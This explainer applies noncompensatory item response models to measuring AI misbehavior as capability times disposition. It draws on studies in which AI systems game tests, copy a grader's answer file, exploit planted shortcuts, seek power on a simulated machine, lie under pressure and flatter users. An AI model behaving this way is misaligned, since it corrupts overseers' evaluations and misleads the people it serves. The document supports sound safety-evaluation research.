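# Noncompensatory item response models of AI misbehavior: when acting badly takes both capability and disposition

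## What does it mean to say that misbehavior needs both capability and disposition?

Item response models are statistical models that estimate hidden traits of test-takers, such as skill in algebra, from their answers to many test questions. Psychologists developed them for exams and questionnaires, and AI researchers now also fit them to AI systems. The simplest ones estimate a single trait. When a question requires two traits, a compensatory model adds them together, so a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. A noncompensatory model does not allow this. For example, someone who cannot read the language of an exam gains nothing from being good at algebra. AI safety researchers often make a similar claim about AI systems, that a system misbehaves only if it is both able and inclined to.

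*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave AI systems a 50-megabyte service log and asked for the identifiers of the entries that met certain conditions. Doing the task honestly takes about eight commands. But the task folder also held a file meant for the grader, containing the finished list. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found the file and copied the answer in two commands.

Now imagine two other systems that never do this. The unaware system never looks in the folder, or looks and does not understand what the file is. The restrained system recognizes the file but works through the log anyway. After a hundred tasks of this kind, both have a record of zero exploits, but their risks are quite different. A somewhat better version of the unaware system may well recognize the file, and the tests give no evidence of what it would do then. The restrained system has already recognized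 the file a hundred times and has not exploited it.

### Capability and disposition

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from the philosophy of dispositions. A standard example of a disposition is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even when it sits untouched on a shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one keeps the glass the same, varies the force, and records how the chance of breaking changes. On their account, an AI system's capabilities and propensities are also dispositions. Both concern what the system would do in situations that may never arise, but they differ in which features of the situation matter.

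A system's capability shows in how its behavior varies with the demands of a task, and its propensity in how its behavior varies with incentives. For arithmetic, the demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Whether a system gives advice that its rules forbid might depend on incentives that don't change how hard the advice is to produce, such as how the user justifies the request, how desperate the user seems, and whether anything suggests that someone is watching.

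Voudouris and colleagues, like philosophers, call both capabilities and propensities dispositions. Here, disposition means only what they call propensity, which is how inclined an AI system is to misbehave when it can. Capability means how hard a task the system can do, and for misbehavior the task includes noticing the opportunity as well as acting on it. The unaware system lacks capability in this sense, even if it could copy a file once someone pointed to it.

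On these definitions, a disposition is more than the rate of misbehavior on one test, just as a glass's fragility is more than its response to one blow. *PropensityBench* (2025) illustrates how much the rate can depend on incentives. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misbehaved in 2.2% and 7.8% of cases under standard tests, but under added pressure, rates among systems with such low scores rose as high as 59.3%.

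Demands and incentives are also harder to separate in practice than in theory, because the same change can be either one, depending on which behavior the tester scores. Thaman made harder variants of each task, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory, but left the available shortcuts as they were. This made the honest task more demanding and also increased the incentive to take the shortcut, since cheating now saved more work. Exploit rates rose in all 13 systems, with o3's rising from 11.8% to 19.6%. Testers therefore have to track the difficulty of the honest task separately from the difficulty of the misbehavior, because only the second concerns the capability to misbehave.

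### The basic item response model

An item response model starts from a table. Each row is a respondent, traditionally a person but now often an AI system, and each column is an item, which is a single question or scenario. Each cell holds a 1 if the respondent answered an exam question correctly or showed the behavior of interest, and a 0 otherwise.

The easiest thing to do with such a table is to average each row. That treats every item as equally informative. An item response model instead gives each respondent a number θ (theta) for the trait and each item a number b for its difficulty, and puts both on one scale. The chance of a 1 then depends on the distance between them. In the two-parameter logistic model, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, take as their starting point, the formula is

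P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Take a system with θ = 2 and an item with b = 1 and a = 1.5. Then a(θ − b) = 1.5, and P = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82, so the system should succeed about four times in five. If the item discriminated twice as sharply, with a = 3, the same system would succeed about 95% of the time. (The "two parameters" in the name are the item's, a and b.)

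θ, a and b can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the ones and zeros in the table, usually for all respondents and items at once. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe this approach as the bedrock of current AI evaluation. They note that two systems with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a similar logistic curve to place AI systems and whole benchmarks on one scale. They acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what an AI system can do, but use one because it is simple.

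These models are used to analyze people's exam results, and we can only infer that they also suit AI systems. They treat whatever the trait does not explain as random error. That assumption is tolerable for people, but Jo and Wilson collect evidence that AI systems' errors shift systematically with a question's wording, formatting and surrounding context.

Voudouris and colleagues have a more basic objection to item response models that estimate everything from the table of results. In such a model, a high difficulty b means only that many systems failed the item, and a low ability θ means only that a system failed items which others passed. The model doesn't explain why an item is hard, so two items can have the same b but require entirely different skills. The estimates also change when someone adds stronger systems to the table or removes weak ones, although no system's ability depends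 on which others took the test. Keeping the item values from an earlier round of testing fixed would reduce this last problem, but those values would still reflect whichever systems took part in that round.

The objection is serious for misbehavior. Few systems may exploit the flaw in an item because it is hard to find, or because there is little to gain from it. An item response model with one trait and one difficulty per item gives the same difficulty, b, in both cases. Its trait, θ, becomes a general "tendency to exploit" that mixes what a system can do with what it is inclined to do. θ may predict further results on similar items, but it does not measure a disposition.

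Voudouris and colleagues grant that the fault lies in how people use the models, not in the mathematics. Psychologists who study memory, for instance, can use theory to predict which arrangement of distractors will make a list harder to recall, then use the model to refine their estimate of the difficulty. The nearest equivalent for AI systems so far is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the method, written rubrics assign each task a level of demand before any system's results are known.

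If an item records whether one named misbehavior occurred, a stronger inclination toward that misbehavior should make it more likely across the whole range, so a curve that only rises is a reasonable first guess. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues think such a curve often doesn't suit a disposition, but the outcome they model is success at a task. A system that is too fond or too afraid of risk will choose badly, so they replace the S-shaped curve with a hill-shaped one that is highest over a range of suitable values.

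### Two conditions and their product

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an AI system with the capabilities to escape human control will cause a loss of control only if it also has a "propensity to use" them in ways that conflict with human intentions. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) start from the same premise in *SysAdmin*. The general term for this relationship is non-compensatory, which Zhou and colleagues apply to two abilities when one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

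As a formula the claim is

P = c × d.

Here P is the probability that the system misbehaves on a given item. The capability component c is the probability that it can misbehave on that item, and the disposition component d is the probability that it does, given that it can.

Suppose one system finds a usable shortcut in 40% of runs and takes it half the time when it does. Its exploit rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Another system finds the shortcut in 80% of runs and takes it a quarter of the time when it does, so its exploit rate is also 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If both improve until they always find the shortcut, and their dispositions don't change, the first will exploit it in 50% of runs and the second in 25%. The unaware system has a c of zero, so its P is zero whatever its d is. The restrained system has a c close to 1 and a d close to 0.

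Because d counts only the occasions on which a system is able to misbehave, the multiplication allows able systems to be more or less inclined to misbehave than others. It does assume that a system that is not able never misbehaves, so the meaning of "able" matters. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents small machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raises the public score but fails on hidden data. Six of the agents each showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both automated judges had classed as cheating. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47.1% of its 34 such runs. If cheating has to be knowing, those runs should not count as misbehavior. If an inflated score is enough, the agent did not need to notice the shortcut to use it, and the definition of c above is too narrow.

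Product models of this form come from educational testing, where a question may require two skills at once. In Jo and Wilson's example, solving 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Replacing the second skill with a disposition is an analogy, and people's exam results cannot show that the analogy holds.

### What a clean record is worth

People commonly infer good character (a small d) from a low rate of misbehavior (a small P), but this is safe only if capability (c) was large.

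Kimi K2.5 shows how misleading a low cheating rate can be. In the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, it cheated in 20.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the seven models; the next lowest was GPT-5.4's, at 50.0%. But in 99 of Kimi's 178 runs, the agent logged no experiment at all. In the other 79, it cheated 46.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from GPT-5.4's rate given the margins of error. Kimi's overall rate is the share of runs with a logged experiment (0.444) multiplied by the cheating rate in those runs (0.468). Logging an experiment is not the same as being able to cheat, so the runs without one do not prove inability. Still, most of Kimi's apparent restraint came from runs with no recorded work that a shortcut could have improved.

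Azarm and colleagues took more care over ability. They made seven AI systems administrators of a simulated Linux machine, gave them 2,800 tasks in all, and looked for power-seeking, such as granting themselves access that a task did not require. After correction against human judgments, the rates ran from 0 to about 5%, which they interpret as minimal spontaneous power-seeking. When they used prompts that openly called for power-seeking, detection reached 100%. That is good evidence that the judges can recognize the behavior, and some evidence that the systems can produce it when told to. It does not show whether the systems noticed opportunities to seek power when nobody mentioned them. Azarm and colleagues also calibrated the judges to distinguish a system that cannot complete its task from one that chooses to seek power. But a low rate is uninformative when a system cannot recognize or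 take an opportunity to seek power, which is different from being unable to complete its assigned task.

A clean record is stronger evidence about disposition when the system is clearly competent. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 86.2% and 88.5% of the standard tasks and exploited none of them. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.9% and exploited in 11.8% of cases. General incompetence cannot explain that difference. Disposition is the likelier explanation, although a system that can do the honest task may still not have seen the shortcut. The true exploit rates of the two Claude systems could also be above zero, with a statistical upper limit of about 1.3%. On the harder variants, their observed rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither rise is statistically significant on its own, but the shortcuts were the same, so every genuine exploit there shows that the system could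 use them at least sometimes.

Researchers sometimes cannot tell whether capability or disposition explains a model's behavior. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used instructions to push AI systems toward making claims about things they do not know. Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side despite these instructions, and the researchers leave open whether it was not capable enough to follow them or resisted them.

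The difference between capability and disposition matters when choosing between systems. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a sandbox study of simulated crimes, argues against picking a system as "safer" on the grounds that it scores lower on dangerous tasks. The system still has its propensity to misbehave, and further training or better software around it can enable it to act on that propensity. Questioning a system afterwards can't replace measurement. Two Claude systems both refused at high rates under the tougher forms of interrogation, although they had differed widely in how much excessive harm they did during the simulation.

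## How do item response models combine two traits?

An item response model calculates c and d in the formula P = c × d from the AI system's traits and the item's difficulties. Both c and d change from item to item, since a system may find one shortcut easily and miss the next. Each system has two traits, capability (θ1) and disposition (θ2). Each item has two difficulties. The first, b1, is high when the misbehavior is hard to notice or carry out, and the second, b2, is high when only a strongly inclined system would go through with it. The differences f1 = θ1 − b1 and f2 = θ2 − b2 measure how far a system exceeds what the item requires, and are negative when it falls short.

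### Adding and multiplying

The two main ways to combine the margins are

compensatory: P = σ(f1 + f2)

product: P = σ(f1) × σ(f2)

where σ is the logistic function, as before. The compensatory model adds the margins and turns the sum into a probability. The product model turns each margin into a probability first, so that c = σ(f1) and d = σ(f2), and then multiplies. Both can also give each trait its own discrimination. With every discrimination at 1, they give these probabilities:

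| f1 (capability) | f2 (disposition) | Compensatory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.91 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 6 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.047 |

The two models make nearly the same predictions when both margins are large, but their predictions differ for a very capable system with little inclination to misbehave. At (3, −3), the compensatory model predicts misbehavior half the time because the surplus of capability cancels the lack of inclination. In the product model, the system is able to misbehave in 95% of cases but does so in only 5% of those, so it misbehaves 4.5% of the time overall. In the last row, capability is higher still. The compensatory model now predicts that the system will almost always misbehave, while the product model's prediction hardly changes.

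The gap at (0, 0) matters less than it seems to, because an analyst can close it by choosing lower difficulties. Under the product model, a system that just meets both requirements has a probability of 0.25. Lowering both difficulties by 0.88 raises that to 0.50, but it raises the product at (3, −3) only to about 0.11, so the models still differ on lopsided systems. Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, made a similar adjustment for a simulated test of 20 items, so that each item had the same overall pass rate under both models. The largest remaining differences were at low levels of either trait.

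Each model can be drawn as a surface whose height is P, with capability (f1) on the horizontal axis and disposition (f2) on the vertical axis. In the compensatory model, the surface rises from the corner where both traits are low to the corner where both are high. Its contour lines are straight diagonals, so P stays the same when capability rises and disposition falls at the same rate. In the product model, the surface has a plateau where both traits are high and slopes down as either one decreases. Its contour lines are bent like a rounded letter L. If disposition is low, no increase in capability alone can raise P to the plateau.

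In the product model, a small rise in capability, f1, increases P at the rate σ(f1)(1 − σ(f1)) × σ(f2). The last factor is the disposition d, so it scales the effect of capability. If a system takes only one in twenty opportunities to misbehave, a gain in capability raises P a twentieth as much as it would for an equally capable system that takes every opportunity. In the compensatory model, a one-unit gain in capability adds 1 to the logit of P whatever the disposition.

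The models also differ in whether they can separate an item's two difficulties. Because f1 + f2 equals θ1 + θ2 − (b1 + b2), the compensatory model uses only the sum of the difficulties, and no amount of data on that item can determine b1 and b2 individually. As in the one-trait model, a flaw that is hard to find can have the same difficulty value as one that is hardly worth exploiting. The product model keeps b1 and b2 separate, at least in principle.

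### From one item to its parts

Compensatory models are closely related to factor analysis, the standard method for finding dimensions in correlated test scores, and are mathematically identical to it under certain conditions. Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, see two problems with using them to study how people solve test items. The dimensions reflect correlations in the data and need not match the steps of the task. Two separate skills can be strongly correlated because schools teach them together, and a skill in which people hardly differ may not show up as a dimension.

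The other problem is adding the traits. When each step of a task relies on the result of the one before, skill at a later step cannot make up for an error at an earlier one. Embretson and Yang therefore multiply the probabilities of success at each step, given success at the previous steps. The definition of d is conditional in the same way.

Sympson had published a product model by 1978. Two years later Susan Whitely, who has also published as Susan Embretson, introduced the multicomponent latent trait model, which ties each factor in the product to a part of the task that testers can give separately. Whitely tried it on verbal analogies. A made-up item of this type would be:

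Thermometer is to temperature as clock is to: (a) hour, (b) time, (c) hand, (d) alarm.

To answer the analogy, a person has to work out the rule (the first thing measures the second) and then find the option that fits. Whitely first gave people full analogy items. Later, the same people did two subtasks made from those items. In the first, they saw the analogy without its answer options and had to state the rule. In the second, they got the item with the correct rule and had to choose an answer. Because the second subtask supplies the rule, it shows how well people can apply it even if they could never have found it themselves.

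In Whitely's model, each component has its own trait and its own difficulty. The two are related by a Rasch model, the simplest item response model, in which all items discriminate equally. Suppose someone's traits exceed the clock item's difficulties by 1 for finding rules and by 1.5 for applying them. The component probabilities are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the chance of solving the item is 0.73 × 0.82 ≈ 0.60. A person with the two margins swapped would have the same chance, but the subtask results would show that the two people need help with different things. Testers of AI systems could use subtasks in a similar way if they can find some that isolate capability or disposition.

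Real test-takers don't follow the product exactly. Some pass both subtasks and still fail the whole item, and others fail a subtask but get the item right, perhaps by guessing. Two more parameters allow for this. One, here written h, is the probability of passing the whole item after passing every subtask. The other, g, is the probability of passing it after failing at least one. With two components the formula becomes

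P = g + (h − g) × c × d.

If h is 0.95 and g is 0.25, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, the person above solves the clock item with probability 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.67. Embretson showed in 1984 how to estimate the component traits and difficulties from each subtask separately, and then estimate h and g by counting how often each of the eight possible patterns of passes and failures on two subtasks and the whole item occurs. For instance, h is the share of cases with both subtasks passed in which the person also passed the item.

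The values g and 1 − h do not always measure guessing and carelessness, as a simulation by Embretson and Yang shows. They generated answers for 2,000 imaginary people on 15 items, using the product formula with no guessing or carelessness built in, yet their counts gave h = 0.64 and g = 0.29. This happened because they drew each whole-item result at random from the product probability, regardless of whether the same person had just passed the subtasks. Someone with a 60% chance at everything will often pass a part and fail the whole, or the reverse. AI systems can also respond differently to the same prompt, so h and g would probably need the same caution there. A system that recognizes a shortcut in a separate test may overlook it in the next full run, even if the system hasn't changed.

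Embretson's 1984 paper also generalized the model to explain where the difficulties come from. In the general component latent trait model, the difficulty of each component is a weighted sum of features that a researcher can score by looking at the item, and each component has its own features and weights. In test questions about a short paragraph, for example, understanding the text is harder when the vocabulary and sentence structure are harder. Deciding on the answer is harder when it takes more inference, and its difficulty also depends on how much of the text is relevant to the question.

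This partly answers the complaint that a difficulty estimated from a table of results means only that many test-takers failed the item. For example, a tester of AI systems could try to predict b1 from the number of files a system must search to find a flaw, and b2 from the amount of work that exploiting the flaw would save. If the predictions were accurate for new items, b1 and b2 would have a meaning that did not depend on which systems took the test.

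The method is less accurate when the features are incomplete. In another part of their simulation, Embretson and Yang used features that correlated at 0.75 and 0.65 with the true difficulties of the two components. These correlations are good by psychology's standards, but the features still missed real differences between items, and the model underestimated how much people varied. The true variance of each trait was 1, but the estimates were 0.69 and 0.55. If the same happens with AI systems, incomplete features will make the systems look more alike than they are.

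Subtasks and whole items can come from different questions, as they did in a synonym test that Maris (1995) analyzed, described by Embretson and Yang. Maris fitted a model with two components, thinking of a possible synonym and judging whether it was right. The model fitted well and showed that thinking of a synonym mattered far more for success. A product model can fit even if people don't work in the steps it assumes, but a bad fit would have counted against the theory.

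All of this assumes that every item needs the same components, which is rarely true of a school exam. Embretson and Yang (2013), in *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, extended the model to broad tests in which some items need one component and others need several, and applied it to a large mathematics test. The extended model can identify a student's weakness in a whole component, such as algebra, or in a narrower attribute within it, such as solving for an unknown.

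Exponents let the required components vary between items. Each factor gets an exponent of 1 if the item needs that component and 0 if it doesn't. A factor raised to the power of 0 equals 1, so components that an item doesn't need drop out of the product. For misbehavior, a single model could then cover both items that need capability and disposition, with P = c × d, and items that need only capability, with P = c¹ × d⁰ = c.

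The 2013 version did not allow for guessing. *Guessing and Cognitive Diagnostics* (Lutz, 2014) added a minimum probability of success to each item. In simulated tests that included guessing, the new version estimated item parameters more accurately, and generally people's traits too. For misbehavior, the equivalent of guessing is producing the behavior by accident. Kimi K2.5 may have done this when it used planted shortcuts with no sign of having noticed them. An item response model without a minimum probability would have to attribute such cases to capability and disposition.

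### All or nothing

In the models so far, traits vary by degree. Cognitive diagnostic models, which educational testers use to find out which skills a student lacks, usually treat each skill as either present or absent. The best-known one that requires every skill at once is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy and-gate". An AND gate is a circuit that switches on only if all its inputs are on.

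In the version that Jo and Wilson set out for AI evaluation, a tester first lists which skills each item needs. For each respondent and item, the model then computes a number η (eta), which is 1 if the respondent has every skill on the list and 0 if any is missing. It is a product of ones and zeros, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. This is the deterministic part. The noise comes from two parameters for each item. The slip parameter, s, is the probability that someone with all the skills gets the item wrong anyway, and the guess parameter, g, is the probability that someone without them gets it right:

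P = 1 − s if η = 1, and P = g if η = 0.

With s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a student who can both add and subtract solves 3 + 4 − 1 with probability 0.9. A student who lacks one or both skills solves it with probability 0.2. Both cases follow from P = g + (1 − s − g) × η, where η is 1 if the student has both skills and 0 otherwise. This is the multicomponent model's formula with 1 − s in place of h and η in place of c × d. The product model becomes DINA when each component's curve steepens into a step.

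A DINA model of misbehavior would sort AI systems into four groups, according to whether they are able and whether they are inclined to misbehave. It makes it easy to see why the unaware system and the restrained system from the first section are confused, since they would be in different groups but have the same probability, g, on every item that needs both traits. But DINA is probably too crude to describe disposition, because measured propensities rise and fall with pressure and incentives, while DINA classes a system as either inclined or not and has no role for b2. The model might work better for narrow abilities, such as whether a system can use a particular tool at all.

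The DINO model replaces DINA's AND gate with an OR gate, so any one of the listed skills is enough. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* illustrates this with insomnia, which either anxiety or depression can cause. The study classes DINO as compensatory, but DINO differs from the compensatory model that adds traits together. In that model, moderate levels of two traits can together do what neither could do alone, whereas in DINO a second skill adds nothing for someone who already has one.

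Some methods mix the AND and OR gates. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* takes a weighted average of their results. Someone with both skills gets a 1, and someone with neither gets a 0. If the AND gate has a weight of 0.7, someone with only one skill gets 0.3, which is the weight of the OR gate.

### What "partially compensatory" means

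Models with continuous traits also have a middle ground, but its name, "partially compensatory", causes confusion because some psychometricians use it for the product model. DeMars (2016) does so in *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models*. Spray and colleagues call the product model noncompensatory, though they think "multiplicative" would be more accurate.

There is a good argument for DeMars's term, because the product model lets one trait make up for the other, up to a ceiling set by the weaker component. A system at (0, 0) has a probability of 0.25 under this model. If its disposition margin falls to −0.5, raising its capability margin to 0.67 brings the probability back to 0.25. If the disposition margin falls to −1, the capability margin has to rise to about 2.6. Below about −1.1, no amount of capability is enough, because d is under 0.25 and the product of c and d can't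 be larger than d.

When both margins are far below zero, the ceiling hardly matters and the two models give almost the same result. At (−3, −3), the compensatory model gives 0.0025 and the product model gives 0.0022. Data from AI systems that are all both weak and disinclined to misbehave would therefore be of very little help in telling which model is right.

Spray and colleagues also use a formula that includes both models as special cases:

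P = exp(f1 + f2) / (1 + exp(f1 + f2) + μ[exp(f1) + exp(f2)]).

The new parameter μ (mu) sets how much compensation an item allows. At μ = 0 the last term disappears, leaving the compensatory model. At μ = 1 the denominator equals (1 + exp(f1)) × (1 + exp(f2)), and the formula becomes the product model.

At μ = 1, the terms in the denominator can be read as the relative weights of four possible situations: the system is neither able nor inclined to misbehave (1), both able and inclined (exp(f1 + f2)), only able (exp(f1)), or only inclined (exp(f2)). P is the weight of "both able and inclined" divided by the total. Lowering μ shrinks the weights of the last two situations, which reach zero at μ = 0. In this sense, a compensatory model (μ = 0) assumes that capability and disposition always occur together or not at all, which is an odd assumption about a system that may be able to misbehave but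 decline to.

At (3, −3), a μ of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.083, which is much closer to the product model's 0.045 than to the compensatory model's 0.50. A probability midway between those two would require a μ of about 0.08. Any μ above zero also limits how high P can go, because P approaches exp(f2) / (exp(f2) + μ) as capability grows without limit. With f2 at −3, this ceiling is 0.047 when μ is 1, 0.09 when μ is 0.5, and 0.33 when μ is 0.1. Only when μ is exactly zero does P approach 1 with growing capability in a system with little inclination to misbehave. An analyst who finds a small μ should therefore check the item's predictions for very capable systems before treating it as compensatory.

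Sources disagree about who introduced this family of models. The documentation for a model-fitting program, *Multidimensional Noncompensatory, Compensatory and Partially Compensatory Item Response Model*, cites the 1990 report by Spray and colleagues. Sim's dissertation on reasoning puzzles, *Use of a Variable Compensation Item Response Model to Assess the Effect*, credits Spray and Ackerman in 1986. The earlier date is probably right, since Ackerman also co-wrote the 1990 report.

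Estimating μ is possible in principle. Spray and colleagues simulated 2,000 test-takers at a time from one of the two extreme models and then fitted the general formula. When the two traits were uncorrelated, the estimates of μ for compensatory data were fairly accurate. The errors grew as the correlation between the traits increased, although the estimates stayed statistically close to the correct end of the scale. Sim's simulations recovered the parameters adequately when the two difficulties of each item were equal. That condition would be hard to accept for misbehavior, because it would mean that flaws that are easy to find are always tempting too. Sim also applied the model to puzzles from a British survey of 14,875 people and found some evidence that the degree of compensation depends on how heavily a puzzle loads working memory. If so, μ is a property of the item, and a single value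 for a whole test may be too simple. It is unknown whether μ varies between scenarios for AI systems.

DeMars compares the product model with another partially compensatory model, which adds the traits and includes an interaction term. In its simplest form, with both difficulties at zero, P = σ(θ1 + θ2 + kθ1θ2). A positive k lowers the probability when one trait is high and the other is low. With k = 0.2, the probability when θ1 = 3 and θ2 = −3 is 0.14, compared with 0.50 without the interaction.

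The interaction model was easier to estimate. In DeMars's simulations, the errors in its item parameters were reasonable, while the product model's were quite large for some items. But the interaction model lacks the product model's ceiling. With k = 0.2 and θ2 = −3, more capability still pushes P toward 1, only more slowly. With k = 0.5 and the same θ2, raising θ1 from 0 to 3 lowers P from 0.047 to 0.011, so a system disinclined to misbehave would misbehave less as it became more capable. That could be true of some AI systems, for example if better understanding helped them recognize and avoid misbehavior. In the interaction model, however, the formula would imply it for every system with a low enough θ2, whether or not better understanding had that effect.

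Other psychometricians instead call Sympson's product model "partially noncompensatory" and have built "fully noncompensatory" models as an alternative. In a small set of simulations, the two kinds fitted about equally well when each was applied to data simulated from its own kind of model, but the fully noncompensatory models gave less biased and less variable estimates.

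## Which kinds of AI misbehavior fit the product model?

For an AI system in a given scenario, the product model is

P = σ(θ − b) × σ(δ + t).

As before, the first factor is c and the second is d. The system's capability is θ, and its disposition is now written δ. The scenario's capability demand is b, and its temptation is t, which is high when even a weakly inclined system would misbehave. Temptation is the earlier b2 with its sign reversed.

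A system with θ = 2 and δ = −3, in a scenario with b = 1 and t = 1, is able to misbehave in 73% of runs and does so in 12% of those, so P is about 0.09. Raising its capability θ to 5 only brings P to 0.12, whereas raising the temptation t to 3 brings it to 0.37. Whether real misbehavior follows this formula depends on the kind of misbehavior, and often on how testers score it.

### The steps of an exploit

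Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained an AI system on coding tasks with weak tests. The system learned to write programs that return an object that compares as equal to anything. For example, if the task were to sort a list and the tests compared the program's output with the correct list, the program would pass without sorting anything.

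To cheat on a coding test deliberately, a system has to notice that a program can pass without solving the task, choose to exploit this, and write code that works. If it notices in 50% of its runs, chooses the exploit in 20% of those, and writes working code in 80% of its attempts, its exploit rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. Noticing the exploit and writing the code depend on capability, so c = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Choosing the exploit depends on disposition, so d = 0.2.

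Every step of this division is arguable. Noticing depends partly on looking, and a system inclined to cheat may look harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three AI systems played Wordle, a word game, ten times in a row. They remembered earlier games and could find the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The simplest explanation is that d was high all along and c jumped when they found the solution. But losing a few games, or having cheated once, may also have raised d. Two other systems never cheated in this setting, and we can't tell whether they failed to find the solution or found it and didn't use it.

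A system can choose to misbehave only if it understands what it is choosing. The system that Beigi and colleagues studied treated exploits as correct solutions in 82% of cases at step 40, early in training. By step 200 it did so in 14%, and in 74% it acknowledged that the program did not solve the task. If only knowing misbehavior counts, c must also include understanding that an exploit is not a solution. Otherwise, many of the early exploits were misbehavior without a decision to misbehave, and neither c nor d describes them well.

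Whether skill at carrying out an exploit matters depends on the scoring. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests how AI agents repair faults, has an AI judge rate how suspicious each run looks, from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 counts as an attempt, which includes probing for solution files, and 0.85 counts as an exploit. An exploit is successful only if it also earns the task's reward. A tester who counts attempts can exclude most of this skill from c, so failed attempts still provide evidence about disposition. But skill can also affect whether a system makes an attempt, since it might not try an exploit it expects to fail at.

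### Accidents and judging errors

As Kimi K2.5 showed, a system can produce the bad output without any sign of having noticed the opportunity. To allow for this, the product model needs a floor, g, which is the probability of misbehaving by accident:

P = g + (1 − g)cd.

The accident happens with probability g, and otherwise the system misbehaves only if it is both able and inclined to. This is the multicomponent model's formula with h set to 1. In the sorting example, a floor of 0.02 raises P from 0.08 to about 0.10. The same floor matters much more for a well-behaved system. If c is 1 and d is 0.01, P is 0.03, and about two thirds of the apparent misbehavior is accidental.

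Benchmark design can lower the floor, as in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which uses coding tasks that no honest program can pass, so every pass implies cheating. Vague instructions probably raise the floor. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, exploitation was far more common on ambiguous problems. Ambiguity might make cheating more tempting because the honest route is unclear, but a system that misread the task could also look as if it had cheated. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so the difference may partly reflect which ones were chosen.

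Judges make errors as well. If a judge catches a share r of real misbehavior and wrongly flags a share f of innocent responses, the measured rate is

f + (r − f)P.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, compared two AI judges with human annotators in a study of how often AI systems give in to insistent users. On 120 replies where the two judges agreed, they caught all 54 cases that most annotators counted as giving in (r = 1) and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 66 (f ≈ 0.03). These error rates are very low, but if only 1% of replies were really misbehavior, a judge with the same rates would report about 4%, and about three out of four flagged replies would be innocent.

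False alarms raise the measured rate in the same way as accidents do, so someone has to read the flagged responses, not just the table of ones and zeros, to distinguish the two. Missed cases lower the measured rate and keep its maximum below 1.

### Exploitation and lying

Deliberate exploitation fits the product model well. Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed their system the same programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what the tests failed to check. Two AI judges scored the answers. The system passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting what the tests accept at about step 47, and for explaining exploits at about step 103. It did not regularly exploit the tests until about step 164.

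This order is what one would expect if exploitation requires those abilities, but many things increase during training, so it is weak evidence by itself. The researchers also ran a more informative experiment. At about step 180, when the system was exploiting in 40% of cases, they switched a copy of it to a reward based on complete tests. Its exploit rate fell to 3%, yet it could still fully explain more than 70% of the exploits it was shown. When the weak tests returned, it was exploiting regularly again within 22 steps. In terms of the product model, d had fallen while c stayed high. (Explaining someone else's exploit is easier than inventing one, so these scores probably overstate c.)

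Lying fits too, because a system can't lie about a fact it doesn't know. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) bases its honesty test on this requirement. Testers first elicit what the system believes and then check whether it contradicts that belief under pressure to lie, as described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Here c is the probability that the system has the relevant belief, and d is the probability that it contradicts the belief when pressed.

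Ren and colleagues found that larger systems were more accurate but not more honest. A test that counted every false statement as a lie would probably have made the larger systems look more honest, because they made fewer mistakes. The product model therefore suits lying only if the test separates lies from errors.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. When a system knows the right answer and abandons it, sycophancy resembles lying and the product model applies. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes such a case, in which two AI systems talked with users who assumed something false. When asked separately to choose between the true and the false statement, both systems chose correctly over 98% of the time, and over 95% of the time for conversations in which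 they had given in immediately. Ignorance can't explain much of their sycophancy, so c was close to 1 and P was roughly equal to d.

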